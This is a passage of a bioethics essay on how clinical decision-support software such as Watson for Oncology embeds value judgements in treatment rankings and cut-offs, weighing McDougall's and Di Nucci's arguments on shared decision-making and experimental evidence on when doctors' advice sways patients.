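Any later system that ranks treatments must also weigh outcomes somehow, so the problem remains after Watson. The weight given to each outcome is at least as hard to find in a general language model as it was in Watson.

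### Values in the evidence itself

Even if a developer avoids all these difficulties and simply presents the evidence, values can still affect which evidence exists and how it appears on the screen. The Dutch ethicist Albert Molewijk and his colleagues call this "implicit normativity". They studied a decision-support tool based on medical evidence and found unstated values in both the production and the presentation of its information.

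A value judgement can first enter a ranking when the evidence is produced, because researchers decide which outcomes to measure, in which patients and for how long. If the trials of A, B and C had recorded survival but not lasting side effects, a system would have no data on harm and could rank the treatments only by survival. It would behave as if *w* were zero, although its developers had never made that choice and might have rejected it.

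Presentation matters even when the figures are complete. Compared with treatment B, treatment A raises the chance of disease-free survival from 64% to 70%, or by 6 people in 100. The same result can be described as lowering the chance of recurrence or death by a sixth, from 36% to 30%, which makes A sound more impressive. In "First the facts, then the values?" (2008), Molewijk and colleagues found implicitly persuasive language even in patient decision aids.

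Narrow models of shared decision-making rely on the doctor's information being neutral. If values have already shaped that information, these models have a problem, because the patient's autonomy is at stake before the conversation starts. Molewijk and colleagues conclude that the people who produce and present medical evidence bear more responsibility for patients' choices than they tend to assume.

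The argument can go too far. If a trial finds that 70% of patients survive without recurrence, that figure is right or wrong regardless of anyone's values. Reporting this outcome and leaving out another makes the information selective, but not false. Some presentations are also clearly fairer than others. Giving both the success rate and the failure rate, as NICE advises, would remove some of the slant, even if no presentation is perfectly neutral.

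In *The impact of individualized evidence-based decision support on aneurysm patients' decision making* (2008), Stiggelbout, Molewijk and colleagues ran a trial with 100 patients who had an abdominal aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. An operation can prevent this but can itself be fatal. Half of the patients received a general brochure, and the others an individualized one with survival information and a ranking of the treatment strategies.

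The patients with the individual brochure understood the important issues better, prepared more questions and agreed less with their surgeon's advice. They had started with a stronger preference for making the decision themselves, but their decisions ended up more surgeon-based. They were also more likely than before to feel that the surgeon saw them as a medical problem. Because the brochure combined a ranking with survival information, the trial can't show which was responsible. Stiggelbout and colleagues also warn against equating autonomy with making the decision oneself. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that better information always gives patients more control.

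### The cut-off that triggers a recommendation

A value judgement can also enter when software turns a probability into advice. Many diagnostic systems produce a probability, for example that a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) shows cancer. Someone has to decide how high the probability must be before the system recommends calling the woman back for more tests, usually a biopsy. A lower cut-off misses fewer cancers but calls back more healthy women.

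Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2022 that no single cut-off is right for every patient, because people differ in how they weigh these two errors. One woman may want any suspicious shadow investigated, while another may worry more about needless surgery, or about treatment for a cancer that would never have harmed her.

Elementary decision theory shows what a cut-off implies. Let *M* be the harm of missing a cancer and *F* the harm of recalling a healthy woman. If the probability of cancer is *p*, recall is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. The cut-off is therefore:

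*p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A woman who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless recall should want a cut-off of 10%. If she considers it 49 times as bad, the cut-off should be 2%. Birch and colleagues mention a cut-off of 70% as an illustration. By this formula, it would suit only someone who thought a needless recall more than twice as bad as a missed cancer. Few people would agree with that, but a doctor who saw only the words "recall recommended" could not tell that the software's cut-off implied it.

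Birch and colleagues compare six ways of using such software and favour two of them. In one, the system reports the probability and the clinician makes a recommendation that takes account of the patient's values. In the other, the system uses those values to tailor the recommendation, and a clinician can overrule it. In the patient groups they surveyed, most respondents worried that a doctor or an algorithm might hide uncertainty from them or deal with it without considering their values. Stanford HAI, the university institute where Creel was a fellow, summarises the position of Birch and colleagues as putting the patient's values first.

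The wording of a questionnaire about patients' values can influence the answers, many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, and the system's probabilities may look more precise than they are. Some patients will also have no view or prefer not to give one, so the system needs a default cut-off. Whoever sets the default makes a value judgement for those patients. The best a developer can do is choose it carefully and say what it is.

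Their example is about screening, but cut-offs affect treatment rankings too. In the New Jersey study, some case descriptions included a score, labelled "high" or "intermediate" for example, from Oncotype DX, a genetic test that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning. If a system lists chemotherapy first for every "high" score, its ranking depends on where someone set the cut-off for "high". Asking the patient about her values later won't correct this if the system uses only the label.

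### Do clinical guidelines do the same?

Defenders of systems that recommend treatments can reply that none of this is peculiar to computers. Clinical guidelines also set out which treatments doctors should offer, and the panels that write them have to weigh benefits against harms. In 2014, for example, NICE lowered the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke at which it recommends offering a statin from 20% to 10%. Newer evidence and cheaper drugs played a part, but no trial can establish how many people should take a daily tablet to prevent one heart attack.

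The reply is correct, and it means that software can inherit value judgements from a guideline without its developers adding any. Several systems in the review by Wu and colleagues are essentially guidelines in the form of a decision tree. When French hospitals introduced one of them, OncoDoc2, into team meetings on breast cancer, the share of decisions that followed the guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%. Some of the earlier departures were probably mistakes. Others may have been concessions to what a patient wanted, but the percentages don't show how many were of each kind. In studies of a similar Dutch system, Oncoguide, the reasons teams gave for their departures were clinical trials, unusual tumours, other illnesses and age. The reported reasons do not include patients' wishes, so there is little sign that doctors were departing from the guidelines to accommodate those wishes.

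The same criticism applies to guidelines that hide value judgements, so they don't justify hiding one in a ranking. A ranking can also mislead in a way that a guideline usually doesn't. A guideline is openly about a group of patients, and a doctor expects to adapt it. A ranked list based on one patient's scans and test results looks as though it has already been adapted to her, but it may fit her tumour closely and take no account of her priorities.

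Guidelines are usually easier to question as well. Many panels publish their reasons, and those that use the GRADE system label some recommendations "conditional", meaning that patients with different values may reasonably choose differently. Watson offered supporting articles but couldn't explain its choices. Taewoo Kang, a breast surgeon in South Korea, told the STAT reporters that it sometimes recommended taxane chemotherapy for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, citing a study of patients whose cancer had spread there. Kang couldn't tell whether the recommendation reflected a mistake about the evidence or a greater willingness to accept side effects for a small benefit, and he needed to know which it was to advise a patient properly.

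### What making the judgement explicit achieves

The most immediate benefit of stating the value judgement is that doctors know whose advice they are passing on. At one Florida hospital that used Watson, a senior doctor told patients that using it was like "a worldwide consultation", although its recommendations came from doctors at a single hospital in New York. Patients who heard this had no reason to ask whether those doctors shared their priorities.

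An explicit weight also shows when the patient's values would change the answer. In the invented example, B ranks first for every *w* from 0.24 to 0.9, so a patient whose *w* is clearly within that range doesn't need to work out an exact number. To find out roughly where a patient stands, the doctor can begin by asking whether she would give up 6 points of survival to avoid 25 points of lasting harm, which is much more useful than asking whether she is happy with the first treatment on the list.

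Outsiders can examine an explicit judgement too. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes this as an opportunity, because AI can reveal values that medical professionals have so far applied without stating them. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* reports a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would show how a system behaves on a set of test cases that involve value judgements. A label might show, for example, that a system's choices match those of most insurers but not most patients, which could help a hospital decide which system to buy.

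A label is less useful in the consultation itself, since an individual patient may disagree with most other patients. If Bob's screen showed that the ranking assumed a *w* of zero, he would know that it left out how much Alice minds discomfort. He would still have to ask her, and the treatments would stay in the same order unless the system could use her answer.

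## The argument against raising values after the ranking

Suppose the system cannot use Alice's answer. Bob could still show her the ranking, explain that it leaves out how much she minds discomfort, and discuss her hopes for as long as she likes. McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* that even this would not be shared decision-making.

Much of the later debate starts from McDougall's paper, partly because so little came before it. In July 2018 she searched the leading bioethics journals for work on the ethics of using AI in patients' medical care and found eight articles from the previous decade. The worry was older than those articles, and she quotes de Dombal, who wrote in 1987 that it should be axiomatic that a computer used for decision support must not contravene the patient's autonomy.

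### McDougall's reasoning

McDougall starts from the usual case for shared decision-making, that the best treatment depends on the patient's values as well as on clinical facts. Her route from there to a conclusion about order has three premises:

1. The ranking rests on values that are not this patient's.
2. Respect for autonomy requires the patient's own values to drive the ranking.
3. Discussing her values afterwards makes them secondary, which does not repair the fault.

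Ranking treatments before discussing the patient's values is therefore not shared decision-making, even if a full discussion comes later. McDougall writes that patients' values "should not be discussed as a reaction to an already ranked list".

McDougall anticipated the reply that doctors could go through Watson's evidence on each option's outcomes and side effects with their patients. IBM had promised in its marketing that doctors and patients would make better choices together. She accepted that such discussions might happen but still called the process "fundamentally different" from shared decision-making. She would have been even more worried by a system that named a single treatment.

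She also separately complained that Watson did nothing to help doctors and patients notice that the ranking involved a value judgement, so they might think the computer had simply worked out the right answer. A plain statement on the screen would largely address that complaint. The complaint about order is more ambitious, because it would stand even if everyone involved knew exactly how the ranking worked.

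McDougall feared a return to paternalism, with the computer in the doctor's place. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* also calls such systems paternalistic, because the programmers' values replace the patient's. But it defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. If a system ranks the treatments before anyone asks about the patient's values, she has not yet expressed a preference, and she can still reject the top treatment when she does. The charge fits a doctor who pressures her to accept the ranking. Otherwise McDougall needs a milder complaint, that someone formed a view of what was best for the patient without asking her.

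### Values that are not the patient's

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied the same year in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, partly by objecting to calling Watson "AI". He reserves that term for artefacts that imitate human abilities, and says Watson is at best machine learning, meaning software that learns from data. He thinks the wrong label makes a product sound more threatening than it is. The premise does not depend on this distinction, because a spreadsheet that sorted treatments by survival would raise the same problem.

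Di Nucci's more serious objection is that McDougall draws general conclusions about AI from one version of one company's product. Watson may have left out patients' values, but that doesn't show that every such system must. Di Nucci thinks these systems are particularly well placed to include them, because they could use large amounts of data and computing power to personalise care in ways that overworked oncologists cannot.

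He is right about products in general, and McDougall would agree, since she wanted developers to build systems that respond to each patient's values. But his objection only limits which systems her argument covers. Her argument still applies to any system that ranks the options before anyone has asked the patient about their values, whatever the technology.

A bigger difficulty is that the premise is ambiguous. It could mean that the values behind a ranking differ from the patient's, or only that they didn't come from the patient. A patient might want the best chance of disease-free survival and be willing to put up with any side effect to get it. In the invented example of treatments A, B and C, a system that ranks by survival would produce the same order she would. The first reading is therefore false of her, and probably of many other people with cancer. The second is true of everyone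 whose doctor uses the system first, but then McDougall has to explain why the source of the values matters when their content is right.

Di Nucci's hopes for personalised medicine raise the possibility of a system that predicts how much survival a patient would trade for fewer side effects, using her age, her job and the choices of thousands of similar patients. Such a system might do better on average than a ranking by survival alone. But its predictions would still be guesses, and neither the doctor nor the patient could tell whether a guess was good without discussing what she wanted. It is therefore easier to defend the more modest premise that a ranking made before that discussion rests on values nobody has checked against the patient's.

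Di Nucci later moved some way towards this. In *Ethics of medical AI*, Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela (2020) say the whole field of palliative care suggests that disease-free survival should not always be the goal of treatment. They also give a reason to worry more about software than about individual doctors. Once a company builds its product around disease-free survival, a goal that people used to argue about becomes the default. Developers also have a motive to pick outcomes that are easy to quantify. Comfort in the last months of life is harder to measure than survival, so it could drop out of the ranking without anyone arguing that it matters less.

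### Advice and decisions

Di Nucci denies that a ranking violates the patient's autonomy, even if it ignores her values. Watson advised a doctor, who then made the decision with the patient. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to involve patients in the decision, but it doesn't require involving them in producing the evidence-based advice. He thinks that would be irresponsible because it would shift a professional task onto the patient.

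This objection exposes a gap in McDougall's reasoning. She starts from the premise that a patient's treatment should suit the patient's values, but it doesn't follow that everything the doctor consults must reflect those values. Blood tests and trial reports don't, and nobody complains that they threaten autonomy.

But a ranking is quite unlike a blood test. A survival figure is evidence, whereas calling a treatment "recommended" is advice and assumes a view of how much survival is worth. Di Nucci's phrase "evidence-based advice" blurs this distinction. In the more careful 2020 chapter, Di Nucci and colleagues point out that Watson gives practical recommendations as well as solving theoretical problems, so doctors need to know what it treats as a good outcome. They also describe a continuum of uses, from giving Watson very little say to letting it determine what the doctor recommends. If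 so, calling its output "advice" does not settle how much of the decision is still open when the patient joins in.

A financial adviser who recommends an investment without asking when the client will need the money has let her down, even though she is free to say no, because a personal recommendation is supposed to take account of her situation. She would not have the same complaint about a newspaper table of funds ranked by ten-year returns.

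The same distinction gives a better version of McDougall's second premise. A doctor who presents a ranking as advice to a particular patient should either base it on that patient's values or tell her whose values it uses. McDougall makes the stronger demand that the patient's values drive the ranking, which makes a list sorted by survival unacceptable even when the doctor says clearly how it is sorted. Her paper offers little argument for this demand.

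### Doctors ranked options before computers did

According to Di Nucci, McDougall objects to a computer doing what doctors already do. Di Nucci assumes that doctors present patients with ranked options and that patients' values enter only at that stage. He argues that any undue pressure this puts on patients existed long before Watson. He also hopes that the "supposed neutrality" of algorithms might reduce the pressure, although he adds in a note that human bias can enter software.

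The survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* asked people about advice from doctors, risk calculators and AI. Concerns about autonomy and patient-centred care came up most often for doctors (11%), then for risk calculators (9%) and AI (6%). One participant wrote that a doctor "Does not take my considerations seriously", and another welcomed risk calculators "but in the end, I want to decide". The percentages don't show that AI treats patients better, since most people have had far more chances to feel ignored by a doctor. But the two comments raise separate concerns, since a patient can have the final say without being listened to, and vice versa.

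A long-standing practice can still be a bad one. McDougall had already conceded that doctors often fall short of the ideal, and she replied that new technology should help them do better. But Di Nucci's comparison also raises a problem for her third premise, because almost any doctor who reads a patient's notes before an appointment will start to favour one treatment. If discussing values afterwards can never make up for ranking the treatments first, all these doctors fail to respect their patients, even those who change their minds as soon as they hear what the patient wants. That is hard to believe, so the premise is too strong as a general rule. McDougall could defend it only by pointing to some difference between software and doctors.

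A doctor's ranking may differ from a machine's in a few relevant ways. Di Nucci and colleagues compare a doctor who defends a treatment with "It's my first choice" and one who says "It was Watson's first choice". Neither has explained the choice, but the patient can at least challenge the first doctor in person, while the second has deferred to an authority she cannot see or question. A doctor can also revise a ranking during the conversation. When Alice mentions her granddaughter, Bob can reconsider, but the list on his screen doesn't change. Doctors also differ from one another, so a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can seek a second opinion, whereas she may get the same list again if the second hospital uses the same software.

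These differences make later discussion a less reliable remedy, but not a useless one. Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?* (2024) gives the best defence of it. Hatherley mainly argues that doctors need not tell patients every time they use such a system. He considers the threat from built-in values negligible, provided that the doctor knows what the values are and discusses the options responsibly. He also points out that other sources contain values. DreaMed Advisor Pro, which recommends insulin doses, is designed to control blood sugar, but tight control can bring a risk of dangerously low levels that some patients would rather avoid. A textbook with the same priority would contain the same value judgement, and nobody expects doctors to tell patients which textbooks have influenced them.

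The textbook comparison is a good argument against a duty to disclose. It is a weaker defence of ranking treatments before raising patients' values, because that defence depends on Hatherley's proviso. The senior doctor in Florida who described Watson to patients as a worldwide consultation can hardly have met it. We also can't assume that clinicians will discuss treatment responsibly, since those in the 2013 video study scored an average of 14 out of 100 for involving patients. Hatherley would say that the fault then lies in the design or use of the system, and that hospitals and developers should deal with serious problems before anyone uses it on patients, which is close to what McDougall wanted.

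*Data over dialogue* (2025) suggests a simpler safeguard. It uses a model of shared decision-making with three phases: "choice talk", in which the patient learns there is a choice, "option talk", which covers the alternatives, and "decision talk", in which doctor and patient settle on one. The doctor would wait until decision talk to discuss the system's recommendation, since raising it earlier might allow the system's values to dominate the decision.

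This proposal separates when the system ranks the options from when the patient hears the ranking, which McDougall treats as one event. If Bob doesn't show Alice the list until she has told him about her granddaughter, she is not reacting to a ranking, even though one is already on his computer. But Bob has seen it, and it may affect the questions he asks.

The bioethics professor interviewed in DataEthics' *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground* recommends using machine learning sooner, at the very start of the encounter, because it won't miss any possible diagnosis or solution and will probably find too many. The professor says the human doctor should then evaluate the results. This is a reason to start with a complete list, but a complete list doesn't have to be ranked.

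### McDougall's rejoinder and the conclusion

Di Nucci had presented McDougall's argument as an example of "techno-apocalyptic" thinking. McDougall (2019) rejected that description in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, replying that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making, and that bioethicists should engage with them critically. The correction is fair, because her original paper had suggested that a well-designed system could prompt doctors and patients to talk about the goals of treatment, which many of them otherwise fail to do.

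McDougall and Di Nucci disagree about less than their papers' titles suggest. Both think a system could take account of patients' values and want the doctor and patient to make the final decision together. Di Nucci shows that McDougall's conclusion is too sweeping. He does not show that a recommendation is value-free, and his own later work implies that it isn't.

The difficulty is that a decision can meet Charles and colleagues' four conditions for shared decision-making even when the system ranks the treatments first. Suppose Bob starts with the ranked list, explains what it leaves out, and asks Alice what matters to her. She tells him, they discuss chemotherapy and palliative care, and they agree on chemotherapy. Both have taken part, shared information, worked towards a consensus and agreed on a treatment.

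McDougall's conclusion requires a further condition about order, and descriptions of the norm don't agree on one. Macri and Roberts put the question about values before the options, while others begin with the evidence. McDougall could answer that Alice and Bob have met the conditions only formally, because a patient who responds to a list contributes less than one whose answers are used to produce it. Changing only the order is one way to test that answer.

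### Two patients who make the same choice

Ruth and Helen have the same cancer and must choose between treatments A, B and C from the invented example. Both give lasting harm half the weight of survival (a *w* of 0.5). Ruth's doctor asks her about this weighting before using the software, and the list she sees runs B, C, A. Helen's doctor begins with a list ranked by survival, which runs A, B, C. He goes through the same figures just as thoroughly and then asks what matters to her. Helen tells him, sets A aside and chooses B.

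Ruth also chooses B. Both women understand the options, neither is under pressure, and they would give the same reasons for their choice. Has Helen's doctor wronged her?

If autonomy requires only consent without coercion, he hasn't. Helen knew the alternatives and agreed freely to the treatment she wanted.

In *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, Pugh (2020) describes a fuller "standard view", which he takes from Beauchamp and Childress. On this view, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and without controlling influences that determine what she does. Helen passes this test too. The list ranked A first and she chose B, so it did not control her.

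Pugh finds the last condition inadequate because it doesn't specify which influences undermine autonomy. Other people influence everyone's decisions, and much of that influence is legitimate. The standard view can therefore clear Helen's doctor, but it offers little guidance on a patient who chose A partly because it was ranked first.

Pugh's own theory, which he calls rationalist, has two dimensions. The decisional dimension concerns whether a person makes her own decision, which requires rational beliefs about the options and a choice that makes sense given her values. The practical dimension concerns whether she can act on that decision. The theory is also procedural, so it assesses how someone reached a decision and does not require an autonomous person to make any particular choice. The order of a consultation is part of how she reached it. In principle, then, the theory could distinguish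 Helen from Ruth, but only if the order had affected her beliefs, her reasoning or her ability to get the treatment she chose, and in this case it affected none of them.

In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes apply the theory to the dispute between McDougall and Di Nucci. They conclude that how Watson presents its results might affect decisional autonomy, while how it produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy. Two changes to Helen's case show how this could happen.

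Suppose first that the screen marks A in green as "recommended", and Helen takes this to mean that doctors have found A to be better overall. She now has a false belief about her options. If she chooses A because of it, her decision is less autonomous, even though nobody meant to mislead her. In a good discussion, her doctor could still correct this belief by explaining what the label means.

Now suppose that the label is accurate but the system drops every treatment with less than a 65% chance of disease-free survival, so only A appears. Helen won't find the treatment that suits her, however carefully she considers what is on the screen, unless her doctor mentions it. McDougall's third premise is right in this case, because talking about values cannot help a patient choose an option that neither she nor her doctor is considering.

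Debrabander and Mertes also propose measuring a system's effect on autonomy by value congruence, the degree to which the chosen treatment matches the patient's stated values. They take the measure from research on patient decision aids. Ruth and Helen would get identical scores. The measure would detect a mismatch if a patient said she wanted to avoid side effects and then chose A. But it could miss the ranking's influence on a patient who saw survival at the top of the screen, told her doctor that survival mattered most to her, and chose A on that basis. The ranking would have influenced both her stated values and her choice, so the two would match.

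Substantive theories of autonomy don't distinguish between the two women either. These theories require an autonomous choice to accord with certain values, so nobody could autonomously choose a life of servitude, for example. Ruth and Helen made the same choice for the same reasons.

Relational accounts of autonomy are more promising for McDougall. *Making autonomy an instrument* contrasts people who think of autonomy as an individual ability with those who emphasise its relational nature. If autonomy depends partly on a person's relationships, Helen's history with doctors matters. If she has always done what they told her, a consultation that opens with a ranked list may lead her to think that most of the deciding has been done and that her part is to raise any objections.

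Such a patient lacks what the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie calls self-authorization, one of her three dimensions of autonomy. It means regarding oneself as having the authority to run one's own life. Pugh suspects that it is less of a concern in medicine than elsewhere, because consent procedures already recognise the patient's authority. That seems optimistic, since a patient can sign a consent form and still feel that she isn't entitled to disagree with a recommendation from her doctor's computer.

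Even so, on a relational account, a consultation that starts with a ranking isn't always wrong. In the original example, Helen had no trouble setting A aside. Her doctor may have known her for years and introduced the list as something to argue with, whereas Ruth's doctor might have read the questions about her values from a form without looking up. The test on this account is whether the doctor's behaviour supports the patient's sense that the decision is hers, and the order in which the ranking and her values come up is only one part of that.

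There is another way to defend McDougall. All these accounts ask whether Helen's choice was autonomous, but McDougall's claim is about whether her doctor respected her autonomy, and he might fail to do that without affecting her choice. For example, three adult children might agree on a care home for their father and then ask him what he thinks. If he prefers a different one and they accept his decision, he gets what he wanted but can still complain that they should have asked him before making up their minds. He would have nothing to complain about if one of them had instead brought a list of care homes sorted by price.

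Helen is in the father's position if her doctor presents A as the best treatment for her. If he presents it as the treatment with the highest chance of disease-free survival, the list is more like the list of prices. So the doctor can wrong Helen in a way that the theories of autonomous choice miss. The wrong is small, since Helen got the treatment she wanted and one sentence from her doctor would have prevented it. It is not enough to show that Helen and her doctor failed to share the decision.

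Real patients will rarely be as steady as Helen. A patient with a *w* of 0.25, for whom A scores 60 and B scores 60.25, would find the two almost equally good, so their order on the screen could easily tip her towards A. By her own standards she would lose only a quarter of a point, whereas Helen would have lost 6.5 points if the list had led her to choose A. If the order has only a weak influence, it will therefore mostly affect patients who lose little by it, at least if they weigh the outcomes accurately. The case against ranking first is much more serious if the influence is strong enough to sway patients like Helen.

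### Whether a ranked list prevents overload

In the 2025 conference paper *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, Gerdes argues that ranking treatments before raising patients' values can protect their autonomy. She accepts that a ranking may nudge patients towards a treatment. But she argues that patients who have to sort through many treatments on their own may be too overwhelmed to make an informed choice, which also threatens their autonomy.

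She imagines a doctor who scrambles the list to avoid influencing the patient. The patient leans towards treatment B over treatment C and asks the doctor which is better. If B is, the patient compares B with A, then perhaps with D, and so on until they are exhausted. A ranked list would spare the patient many of these comparisons, so they could use their energy to think through what each treatment would mean for them and rearrange the list according to their own values.

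Gerdes defends the nudge itself as choice architecture, which means arranging options in a way that influences what people choose. She draws on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's "libertarian paternalism", in which the designer steers people towards a good option but leaves them free to take another. She suggests that a ranking can be justified if it reflects what a rational agent would consider to be in their own best interest.

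Her example is XDECIDE, a system for cancer care that draws on a registry of patient outcomes, published research and specialists' knowledge. The software ranks treatments, which human experts then discuss. The patient and the oncologist receive the final report on an interactive website, where each can suggest the treatment they prefer.

Overload is a real problem, and it gets worse as the list of treatments gets longer. The patient in Gerdes's story keeps the better treatment each time and compares it with the next, so she needs *n* − 1 comparisons for *n* treatments, which is 3 for four treatments and 9 for ten. Comparing every pair would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four treatments and 45 for ten, and nobody should have to make 45 comparisons in the week after a cancer diagnosis.

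However, the story assumes that the doctor can say which of two treatments is better "from an expert perspective". The doctor can do this for some pairs, such as B and the clearly worse treatment D in the invented example. But the order of A and B depends on the patient's *w*, so a ranking by generic values makes that comparison easier only by replacing her values with generic ones.

The appeal to a rational agent has the same problem. Helen puts B first and a patient with a *w* of 0.1 puts A first, though both are rational. If rational people disagree about the order, their rationality can't justify showing all of them the same one.

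Gerdes argues well against a scrambled list, but McDougall never asked for one. A doctor can make a list manageable by leaving out treatments like D, or by grouping the others into surgery, drugs and no treatment. Or the doctor can ask the patient a question or two about the trade-offs she would accept, then rank the options. With only A, B and C to choose from, one question about A and B may be enough to find Helen's first choice. Avoiding overload is therefore at least as good a reason to ask about values first as to rank first.

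Gerdes is more persuasive on two points. First, even a randomly ordered list has something at the top, so whoever designs the screen will influence patients, intentionally or not. Second, some patients are in no state to discuss trade-offs. She notes that in a crisis even a single option can overwhelm someone. Asking such patients to describe their values before they have heard about any treatment could make things worse.

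A default order may be kind to these patients, but the doctor needs to be able to defend it. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that where a system's output ought to meet certain standards, it is desirable for users to understand why it meets them. A doctor could tell a patient that the list is ordered by survival because most people in her situation care about survival above all, and ask whether she does too. That would be a reasonable justification if it were true, but checking it would require asking a good number of those people, because trial results on disease-free survival don't show what patients care about most.

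XDECIDE comes closer to a shared decision than McDougall's third premise allows. The patient responds to a list that others have ranked, but she receives the same report as her oncologist and can propose a different treatment. If she feels free to do that, the order of the list doesn't have to make her views secondary. Gerdes assumes that patients can rearrange a ranked list to suit themselves, and experiments can test whether they do.

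## Whether a recommendation seen first changes what people choose

McDougall's claim that a later discussion cannot repair a ranking depends partly on how patients respond to seeing the ranking first. Helen saw the wrong treatment for her ranked first and still chose the one that suited her. If most patients can do the same, a good discussion repairs most of the damage, but McDougall has a stronger case if the list sways them.

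Suppose Helen had chosen A instead. She might have learned from the list, for example, that A gives the best chance of disease-free survival. She might have deferred to the list, assuming that whoever ranked the treatments knew best. Or A might have influenced her because she saw it first and judged the others against it, which psychologists call anchoring.

Learning from a recommendation doesn't threaten Helen's autonomy, since it gives her better reasons for her choice. Deference can be autonomous too, because patients may let someone they trust weigh the options for them. But the software had no information about Helen's priorities, and she would have been deferring to it about how much survival is worth, perhaps without realising it. Anchoring is harder to excuse, because a treatment's position on a screen is no reason to choose it.

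Experiments can partly separate learning, deference and anchoring. If people learn from advice, they should follow good advice more often than bad. If they defer to the adviser, whether they follow the advice should depend on who gives it. If they anchor on the advice, it should influence them more when they see it before forming their own view.

### How far doctors' recommendations sway patients

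In *The Role of Physicians’ Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002) gave 102 volunteers imaginary decisions in which the best treatment for their health was obvious, so they had little to learn from a doctor's recommendation. The doctor in the story recommended that treatment, recommended against it or gave no advice, and the recommendations significantly influenced the volunteers' choices. Those who followed the bad advice were probably deferring to the doctor, though some may have assumed that the doctor knew something the questionnaire had left out.

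Preference-sensitive decisions are a closer match for shared decision-making. In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine that they had torn a knee ligament. Surgery and physiotherapy are about equally successful for most people with this injury. The participants stated a preference, then heard a recording of a doctor recommending one of the two treatments, chosen at random. Their preferences moved towards the recommended treatment.

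People may not notice that a recommendation has influenced them. Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally*, showed 324 patients and 360 other people a video of a doctor describing two treatments. In some versions, the doctor added that his experiences with one of them had been very good. This moved viewers' preferences towards that treatment by a small but statistically significant 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Yet viewers of both versions expected to have about the same say in the decision (5.0 and 5.1 out of 7). A hospital that only asked patients whether they felt involved could therefore miss the effect of a recommendation.

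These were all imaginary choices. Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues (2017) studied real ones in *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions*, which followed 257 men with early prostate cancer. According to a summary by Meinhardt and colleagues, the urologist's recommendation influenced the treatment more than the man's own preference did, and the recommendation depended mainly on his age and the tissue findings. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported related figures from Peter Ubel, one of the researchers. Of 44 men who leaned towards active surveillance (monitoring the cancer without treating it) before their appointment, 55% had treatment, compared with 46% of 119 men with no leaning.

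Nobody randomised the urologists' advice, so good medical reasons may explain part of this. A urologist should warn a man against surveillance if his tumour looks aggressive. But the men had read a booklet about their options, and researchers had asked for their views before the appointment. Asking early did little to help them if the urologist's advice didn't take their views into account.

Doctors can also steer patients without an open recommendation. *Implicit persuasion in medical decision-making*, by Engelhardt, Pieterse and Stiggelbout, describes an analysis of 105 consultations about drug treatment after breast cancer surgery. Every consultation contained at least two kinds of implicit persuasion, and the median was five. Most of it favoured treatment, although 53% of the women had stage 1 disease, for which going without drug treatment is generally a reasonable option. In eight out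 of ten consultations, the oncologist presented the advice as expert consensus, with phrases like "As a profession we have decided that". In two-thirds, the oncologist described side effects after the decision, so the women chose mainly on the expected benefits, which is close to ranking treatments with *w* at zero.

The recordings show that removing the software would not make a consultation neutral, but they can't show how many women would have chosen differently after a more balanced conversation.

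### Advice before or after the patient's own view

Hamann, Kissling and Mendel (2016), in *Does it matter whether physicians’ recommendations are given early or late*, came closest to testing whether order matters. They asked 208 inpatients with schizophrenia, at 21 German hospitals, to choose between two fictitious drugs that worked equally well but had different side effects. Most patients in a small pretest had preferred drug B, so the researchers made all the advice favour drug A. One group received no advice. A second group read "your physician recommends" drug A together with the descriptions of the drugs. The third group read the descriptions and chose a drug, then received the same advice and chose again.

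Sheikh and Sunstein (2019), in *Respecting autonomy*, ran a similar comparison online with 508 people who imagined having a sore throat. There was a 50% chance that the cause was bacterial, in which case antibiotics would shorten the illness by 12 to 16 hours. Antibiotics would also cause diarrhoea in about 1 person in 10. The doctor strongly advised some participants against antibiotics before explaining these facts, and others afterwards. Other participants received only the facts or only the advice.

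The table shows how many people made the choice that the doctor favoured.

| Experiment | No advice | Advice first | Advice last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamann and colleagues: chose drug A | 42% | 51% | 71% |
| Sheikh and Sunstein: declined antibiotics | 41% | 45% | 63% |

In both experiments, the same advice had much more effect when it came last than when it came early. The small advantage of early advice over no advice could easily be due to chance. Anchoring should have made early advice more powerful, and the result surprised the researchers. Sheikh and Sunstein had informally asked behavioural experts to predict it, and most guessed wrong.

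Deference probably explains some of the result. Of the 47 German patients who chose drug B before receiving advice, 27 switched afterward. Hamann and colleagues suggest that the advice may have carried more authority at that stage, or that patients did not want to contradict their doctor. Asking someone the same question twice, with a recommendation in between, may also imply that the first answer was wrong. In the sore throat experiment, the effect of order came from people who had said they would rather follow the doctor's opinion. Of these, 64% asked for antibiotics when the opinion came first and 33% when it came last.

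Another explanation is that people give most weight to whatever they heard last. When the doctor gave only her opinion, 62% followed it, about as many as when she gave it after the facts. Facts that came after the opinion seem to have cancelled most of its influence. This is evidence against McDougall's third premise, because it suggests that a discussion between a recommendation and the patient's decision can undo much of the recommendation's effect.

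The German experiment used a pretest with only 15 patients to find a drug that about 20% would choose without advice, but 42% chose it in the experiment itself. The researchers also allocated patients by shuffling the forms, which is not strict randomisation. Two experiments with imaginary choices are too few to establish that late advice generally has a stronger effect.

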